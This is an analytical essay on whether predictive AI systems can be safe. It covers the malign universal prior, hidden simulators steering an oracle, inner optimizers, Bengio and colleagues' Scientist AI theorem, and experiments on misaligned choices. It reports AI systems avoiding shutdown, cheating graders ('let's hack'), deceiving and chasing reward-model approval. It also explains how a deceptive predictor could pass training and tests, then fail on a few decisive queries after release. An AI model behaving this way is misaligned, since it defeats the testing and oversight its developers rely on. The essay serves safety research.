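The fourth premise depends on how many bits each hypothesis needs. Let $t$ be the number of bits needed to describe our universe and pick out our sensor. The inhabitants' program needs $w$ bits for their world and $c$ bits for the place where it reads its output. They must also choose our sensor's data out of everything they could imitate. If they chose in proportion to the prior, this would cost another $t$ bits. But they care only about data that someone uses for important decisions. If such data make up a fraction $2^{-s}$ of the total weight, they save $s$ bits, and their hypothesis is shorter when

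$$w+c+(t-s)<t,\quad\text{that is, when } s>w+c.$$

Xu guesses that they would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, those whose version of the prior gives their own world a short description. He also guesses that one decision in 1,000 is important. Together, these two factors save only 30 to 40 bits, while his 16-byte world takes 128 bits to describe.

Wyeth describes another way to reduce the number of bits needed. A sensor could be anywhere, even inside a star or a dust cloud, but the inhabitants would consider only places with decision makers. Specifying one cubic metre of the observable universe takes about 268 bits. If only $10^{20}$ cubic metres mattered, specifying one of them would take 66 bits, and the difference of about 200 bits would be enough to offset those needed to describe Xu's world.

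The intended hypothesis could save the same bits by adding an instruction to look for a sensor whose data someone is using for an important prediction. The critic expects this direct instruction to be the shorter way to get the saving. Christiano expects it to be long in a bare programming language, and thinks a simple world whose inhabitants come to understand the idea for themselves would take fewer bits to specify. The argument depends on which is shorter, and nobody has measured either length.

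Wyeth thinks the difference is probably small. He was sceptical of the whole argument until he saw that it exploits a real fault in the universal prior. Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer, so it needs extra bits to explain why its data come from a machine and not a dust cloud. An embedded reasoner shouldn't be surprised that its data come from a machine, because anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it.

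### What changes when computation is limited

Penalising programs for their running time, as the speed prior does, makes worlds with long histories much less probable. Xu reports Evan Hubinger's counterargument that a fast program may still run a slower one inside it. For example, a program might search for a good neural network and then use it, without taking the extra time to find a fast one.

A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests allowing only programs up to a certain length and running time. This predictor is computable and still has a similar error bound, but only relative to programs within those limits. Another commenter replies that a time limit would usually also exclude an exact simulation of our universe. The best remaining program might be a more efficient prediction method with its own prior, and possibly its own goals.

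According to a review below Xu's article, the problem doesn't require the universal prior. It requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses about the predictor's own observations, and enough intelligence to reason about which civilisations might simulate the predictor. A predictor could do this reasoning without simulating any of those civilisations' worlds.

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, gives an example. People deciding whether to go to war with an alien neighbour or give in to its demands ask an honest oracle whether their president would approve of each choice ten years later. War would normally be the better choice. The oracle calculates that it is probably in a simulation, because simulating oracles at such moments takes little compute and is therefore common. It also calculates that most simulators would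 favour the aliens and would show it an approving president only if it recommended giving in. It therefore predicts approval for giving in.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking for a probability. The decision matters far more if the world is real than if it is a short simulation, so the users needed an answer weighted by the stakes. They could also ask the oracle to suppose that it is not in a simulation, but they would need a definition of "simulation" that excludes the right hypotheses. Matolcsi and Wyeth doubt the problem will matter much in practice.

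### Modelling an agent without being steered by it

Any good predictor has to represent agents. To forecast a minister's speech, it must model what she wants, and if she is going to lie, it should predict the lie. Her aims affect the forecast only through what she does, so a good forecast of tomorrow's tide would be the same if she wanted the opposite policy. The hidden forecasters supply the model's forecasts, so their aims could change even the forecast of the tide.

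The alien example is less clear. If simulators really controlled what the oracle saw next, a correct forecast would have to depend on their wishes. The oracle would then be correctly predicting what it will observe, as it was built to do, but its users wanted to know about their own world.

A predictor can also pass on an agent's influence even when it represents that agent correctly. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and colleagues, examines the effects of asking a predictor to continue a text that a future AI system might have written. For example, a user might supply the title of a brilliant paper on AI safety, dated 2040, and ask for the rest. If the most likely author is an AI system with its own aims, an accurate predictor will produce what that system would write, including any advice meant to mislead readers.

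Asking for a better paper makes an AI author more likely. Suppose such an AI system would write 1% of papers with this title. If the prompt implies a quality that 10% of human papers and 50% of AI papers would reach, the probability of an AI author is about 5%. If it implies a quality that only 0.01% of human papers but 10% of AI papers would reach, the probability is 91%. Users can reduce the risk by asking for work that people could plausibly have done, though this gets them less help.

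### Claims, facts and the hidden strategic actor

In the Scientist AI design, the future paper would be a communication act. A user could ask separately for the probability that someone will write it and the probability that the method it describes is safe. The author's skill at persuasion should affect only the first answer, provided the Predictor has learned the intended meaning of "safe". Asking separately protects the user less if they take the method from the predicted paper, because the author may have designed the method to pass this kind of check.

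The design also removes one advantage of the hidden forecasters. Its hypotheses are about named statements, so they need no bits to locate a camera in space. According to the review below Xu's article, any robust defence probably has to stop hypotheses from referring directly to the predictor's observations. But marking the records doesn't restrict how a hypothesis explains them. A causal model in this design is a program, and it could work out how one statement depends on others by simulating a world whose inhabitants supply the answers.

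Bengio and colleagues consider "a posterior explaining the data through a hidden strategic actor" alongside inner optimizers and ordinary approximation errors. They respond to all three by arguing that serious harm requires many coordinated errors.

The argument does not work for the hidden actor, because it defines errors as differences from the posterior. If the posterior follows a hidden actor, a Predictor that matches the posterior exactly has no errors by this definition. For a perfectly trained Predictor, the paper relies on a separate condition, that the guarded system's risk of harm is below a threshold, but it calculates this risk using the same posterior. A hidden actor that made dangerous answers look safe could therefore make the condition appear to hold.

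Bengio and colleagues also expect mechanisms that could support a difficult harm to occupy only a small part of a broad prior. This is plausible, but Christiano's argument doesn't require such mechanisms to be common. If the data rule out everything except the correct model and one hidden-actor hypothesis, and both fit the data equally well, the shorter one gets most of the probability, as with the two models of the diamond in the vault.

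The Explainer offers some protection. If an explanation involves an agent, it should appear among the statements the Explainer generates, where people can audit it, unless the network can't put it into words.

### Answering only when the leading hypotheses agree

Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, had earlier proved a relevant bound with Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda for a system that learns to imitate a person. The system gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses about the person assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do. If an event would have been unlikely with the person acting throughout, the theorem limits how likely it can become with the imitator acting. Requests for help also become rare. The proof assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, and the ideal system needs far too much computation to run.

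A predictor could follow a similar rule and answer only when its leading hypotheses agree. Hidden forecasters would do no harm while they predicted correctly. On the decisive query, they would disagree with the correct hypothesis, and the system would abstain or ask a person.

The rule fails if the correct hypothesis isn't among the leaders. When the data come from that hypothesis, the chance that its posterior weight ever falls below a hundredth of its prior weight is at most 1%, so a threshold set there would almost certainly keep it in the comparison. But if its prior weight is $2^{-1000}$, the threshold also admits an enormous number of other hypotheses, and the system would have to abstain on nearly everything until the data had ruled most of them out. A commenter on Xu's article describes the same dilemma. If the system stops for every small disagreement, it will always be stopping,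 but if it ignores small disagreements, it may ignore the true hypothesis, because the hostile ones could be astronomically more probable.

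## Can training produce a predictor that pursues a goal?

A trained predictor could have aims of its own even if no hypothesis in the ideal posterior did. Training searches through possible network settings for one with a low error, and some of those settings make the network itself carry out searches. Evan Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer, in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019).

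A predictor's inner search can be harmless. For example, a network may search for strong moves to predict a chess master's next move, or search for a proof to judge a conjecture. A search is worrying if it selects the predictor's answers based on the effects those answers will have.

A low training error can't rule out that a predictor pursues a goal, because different objectives can lead to the same answers on the training data. Suppose a network has learned the objective of making its answers match the records. As long as all the records describe the past, it can only achieve this by predicting accurately, so it scores as well as a network that only predicts. Once people read its answers, it could also succeed by making self-fulfilling forecasts. Consequence-invariant training never rewards this steering, but it doesn't penalise the objective that leads to it either.

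### Why a low average error is not enough

A few decisive answers barely affect a network's average error. Suppose a network answers 10 million queries as well as an honest predictor would, except for ten that it gets completely wrong. Those ten raise its average squared error by at most one millionth, which nobody will notice if two honest training runs typically differ by a thousandth.

An inner optimizer could choose to fail on the ten queries that matter most, which a random fault would rarely affect. If it recognised that it was in training, it might answer honestly so that developers would keep it, and pursue its own objective only after release. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. A query that mentions a date later than anything in the dataset could be enough evidence that training is over.

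The Scientist AI Predictor has no memory of earlier queries, which Bengio and colleagues consider a protection against strategies that require memory. However, copies of a program can coordinate without memory or communication if they all follow the same rule, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

The embedded agency survey illustrates how little testing alone can prove. Suppose a program must print only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. Among all programs of length $L$ that eventually print a 0, one takes the longest to do so. A tester who only watches a program of that length would have to wait that long to be certain it will never print a 0.

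This delay is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. In a closely related measure, the longest run that eventually stops among two-symbol Turing machines with five states takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, the number of steps is too large to write out in ordinary digits.

Averaging over programs instead of taking the worst one doesn't help. The number of programs of length $L$ grows only exponentially, so even if all the others were easy to test, dividing the longest delay by the number of programs would still leave an uncomputable function. Allowing only fast programs doesn't help either, because a slightly longer program can wait much longer before printing its 0.

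These results concern whether observing a program can give certainty about it. A tester who could read the code might be able to show that many programs are safe at once, but trained networks are hard to read. One could also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous network.

### Three steps to a safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues make this argument for the Predictor in three steps:

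1. The harms they consider require many coordinated errors.
2. Predictors that make those errors are rare at every level of training error.
3. Training contains no signal that favours them.

Their example for the first step is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that causing severe illness in 100 healthy users would take 100 harmful replies to each of them, all of which the guardrail would have to judge safe. If one predictor in 100 makes any particular one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is

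$$0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}.$$

They give this number only to indicate scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. In his 2025 talk, Bengio made a similar estimate for Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability $10^{-200}$.

The theorem defines danger by the effect of releasing a predictor's answers. Let $\gamma_Q$ be the policy of releasing the answers of predictor $Q$ whenever its guardrail allows it. The remaining risk is

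$$a_H(Q)=\Big[\operatorname{logit}P_n\big(H\mid\text{do}(\widetilde Q=\gamma_Q)\big)-\operatorname{logit}P_n\big(H\mid\text{do}(\widetilde Q=\text{no prediction})\big)\Big]_+,$$

which compares this policy with never releasing anything. A predictor is dangerous if $a_H(Q)$ exceeds a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$ that the designers choose. With a limit of 0.1, for example, a predictor is dangerous if its answers together raise the odds of harm by more than about 10.5%.

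The second step compares predictors with similar training errors. Bengio and colleagues divide all predictors into narrow bands by their error. Within each band, some fraction of the predictors that random initialisation could produce is dangerous. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest such fraction in any band. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band. The theorem states that at every training step,

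$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If at most one random predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band, and training can multiply that fraction by at most 1,000, the bound is $10^{-12}\times10^{3}=10^{-9}$, or one in a billion. If training can multiply it by $10^{12}$, the bound is 1, which is uninformative.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof is short. The dangerous fraction is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$ in every band that training might reach, so the average over all bands can't be higher. The only hard part is showing that $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are small.

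Requirement 5.23 in the paper is that a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists. A value of $10^{12}$ would satisfy it, so the requirement alone guarantees very little. Bengio and colleagues argue that the value should be small because training has no signal toward dangerous predictors and could favour them only through accidental correlations. They also assume that training never reaches a kind of predictor that random initialisation could not have produced. They acknowledge that nobody has formally shown that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small for any specific harm.

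An appendix supports the second step with geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as a vector in a space with about as many dimensions as there are possible queries. The training error determines the vector's length, and a harmful plan requires particular directions to account for an unusually large share of that length. If the space has a million dimensions, 100 of them relevant to the harm, and the vector is equally likely to point in any direction, those 100 dimensions account on average for one ten-thousandth of the squared length. If harm requires ten times that share, the appendix's formula puts the probability below $10^{-304}$.

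According to the appendix, the increase due to training probably depends on the number of harm-relevant dimensions rather than the much larger total number of dimensions. Even if training multiplied the probability by $e^{100}$, about $10^{43}$, it would still be below $10^{-261}$.

These numbers hold only if the errors can vary in a million independent directions. A network computes all its answers with the same weights, so a change to the weights that affects one answer usually affects many others. If the errors could vary in only 10,000 independent directions, the 100 harmful ones would account for a hundredth of the squared length on average. That is ten times the share that harm requires, so the bound would provide no protection. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can fail if harmful errors line up with the directions in which predictors at the same error level vary most.

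The paper also offers a weaker result, about the limit of unlimited training, for readers who doubt Requirement 5.23. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, the risk from releasing the Predictor's answers approaches the risk from releasing the posterior's answers. This helps only if the posterior's answers are safe enough. The result also requires the Predictor to become accurate on the decisive queries, but the paper's accuracy argument assumes only that serious errors become a vanishing share of the queries people ask, and that share could include a treacherous turn.

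### How could anyone test it?

Bengio and colleagues propose testing the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Developers would train many networks from different random starting points, group them by error and search each group for dangerous networks. Finding many would show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$ is larger than claimed.

Finding no dangerous predictor would prove much less than finding one. To support a bound of one in a billion on the chance that a training run produces a dangerous predictor, we would need about 3 billion independent runs without one, just as we need 3,000 answers without a mistake to support an error rate below one in 1,000. Sampling randomly initialised networks would be no easier, because almost none would have a low error, and the low-error bands are the important ones.

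The appendix also suggests testing whether, among networks with the same error, information available during training, such as the size of the updates, predicts which networks are dangerous. If it did, training could favour the dangerous ones by accident. Researchers would need a stand-in for "dangerous", since the definition uses the exact posterior, which nobody can compute.

### One cause for many errors

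The Go example also shows why counting errors can be misleading. Random play almost never produces 100 good moves in a row, but Go programs do it regularly because one search procedure selects every move. An inner objective could coordinate 10,000 errors in the same way. The probability of those errors therefore depends on how often such an objective occurs among predictors with the same training error, not on the chance of 10,000 separate accidents.

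Training might often produce a predictor that pursues a goal if goal-directed computation is an efficient way to predict. Suppose that a predictor with an inner search needs 900 bits to reach a given low error, one without a search needs 1,000, and each additional bit halves the probability that random initialisation produces the predictor. Both kinds are extremely rare among all networks, but within this error band, predictors with a search outnumber the others by $2^{100}$ to 1. If one in 1,000 of the predictors with a search has a dangerous objective, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least about 0.001, and no value of $C_{\text{bad}}$ can bring the bound below that.

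A defender can reply that good prediction may require search but not a preference about what happens in the world. Adding such a preference takes extra bits and doesn't lower the error, so the dangerous share could be far below one in 1,000. This reply is plausible if the network has to store the preference separately, but weaker for an objective such as matching the records, which may be as simple as the honest objective.

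Bengio and colleagues also argue that an inner optimizer would be detectable. Either its aims would appear among the Explainer's statements, or it would have to give many wrong answers to safety questions, which would raise the training error. This argument is strongest for plans that need sustained deception. An optimizer that needed only ten wrong answers, and gave them only after release, would raise the error very little.

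Some harms need even fewer errors. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, a harm that needs three independent errors would affect one predictor in a million, while a harm that needs only one would affect one in 100. Wrongly judging a single virus design to be harmless could be enough. The argument covers only harms that require many errors or very large ones, so it doesn't show that an ordinary mistake like this is unlikely.

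Honest, uncoordinated mistakes are also out of scope, but one misconception can affect many answers, as in the earlier encryption example. A predictor that underestimates how much flattery harms people who are becoming ill may approve all 10,000 of the chatbot's harmful replies without having any goal. This predictor is dangerous under the paper's definition, which depends on the harm and not the motive. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is therefore small only if hidden goals and shared misconceptions are both rare.

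### Learning without acting

Critics of the Scientist AI also doubt that a predictor that never acts can be both safe and competitive. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent. This would be dangerous even if the predictor had no goal of its own, because people could follow the plan, so the guardrail would have to catch it.

The same critics argue that a system trained on passive data can't distinguish causes from correlations without further assumptions, so laboratories that let their systems experiment will stay ahead. One reply is that some helpful assumptions are easy to obtain. Causes generally come before their effects, for instance, and people usually describe causes correctly. Bengio and colleagues add that people or the scaffold can gather information, which later datasets can include. But they acknowledge that their argument doesn't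 cover a Predictor trained on feedback from its own interactions. If competition pushed a developer to train it this way, the third step would no longer hold.

Another criticism is that a predictor trained on human writing may learn to play a malicious character. The design is meant to prevent this by marking what people write as claims. Experiments would have to show whether the marking works, and the evidence so far comes from ordinary language models, which learn from unmarked text.

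### Goals of the predictor and goals of its characters

A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text. *On the functional self of LLMs* describes it as something like a simulator of every person or process behind its training text, with no reason to identify with any of them. Developers usually train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. If the assistant then states a goal, the goal may belong to a character whose words the model is predicting.

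*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how training text shapes this character. The researchers trained base models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of text) each, changing only the material about AI. In one version, they removed most of it. In two others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The models then answered 4,174 questions as an AI assistant, choosing between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown.

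The table shows the share of misaligned choices. The invented documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but not like those in the questions drawn from textbooks.

| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
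| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is weak evidence of a tendency to misbehave, although the average could hide strong tendencies in opposite directions on different questions. The drop to 9% is much clearer, and suggests that the answers depend on the training text about AI systems, as one would expect of a predictor. It doesn't show whether the model pursues a goal of its own.

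Tice and colleagues then trained all the models to follow instructions and to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. When the prompt also asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered text. The early training text still affected the models' choices, but by this stage they had been trained on preferences as well as prediction.

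In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which also had further training. They wrote the start of the model's private reasoning, using words about hiding a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a standard goal in stories about dangerous AI. They think it very unlikely that Claude's later training encouraged this goal, and more likely that the model was continuing the text with a familiar kind of character.

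*What secret goals does Claude think it has?* repeated this with 100 completions from Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.5, and only 13% of them involved paperclips. The opening words already imply a secret goal, so a good prediction has to include one. If the models had a single fixed goal and were reporting it, the completions should have been more alike. But a model that was hiding its real goal could also have invented a different one each time.

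Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has any agency apart from its characters. It may play the assistant for reasons of its own, or it may work like a simulation engine and only compute what the assistant would probably do. Either possibility can explain the same well-behaved conversation.

### Models trained by reward

The clearest reports of models pursuing a score come from reinforcement learning. The Scientist AI design excludes reinforcement learning where the reward depends on the effects of the model's answers. A LessWrong page with the same title as Anthropic's post *the persona selection model* mentions two cases. In one of OpenAI's training runs, models cheated the grading system to get higher scores, and their written reasoning included the words "let's hack". In an Anthropic experiment, a model learned to do what it believed a reward model would favour, even when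 this earned it no reward.

The second case resembles an inner objective, because the model kept pursuing approval where training no longer rewarded it. It shows that a learned aim can differ from the training signal. But the model's outputs affected its reward during training, so the result is only indirect evidence about a predictor trained on fixed records.

Bengio and colleagues also cite reports of deception and resistance to shutdown in current AI systems. They suspect two causes, imitation of people and training by reward. The two are hard to separate in these reports because the systems have usually been trained in both ways. Partly for this reason, the design does not start from an existing language model, though they think experiments that do could still provide useful evidence.

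A more direct test for a predictor would look for errors that favour the same outcome across unrelated subjects. Suppose researchers have the answers to 10,000 questions and the predictor does not. For half the questions, a forecast that is too low would lead people to rely on the predictor more, and for the other half it would make no difference. If individual forecasts typically miss by about 0.4, chance alone should make the average errors of the two halves differ by less than two percentage points in about 99% of tests. A larger difference would be a reason to investigate, though a predictor that skews its forecast only on one decisive query would pass.
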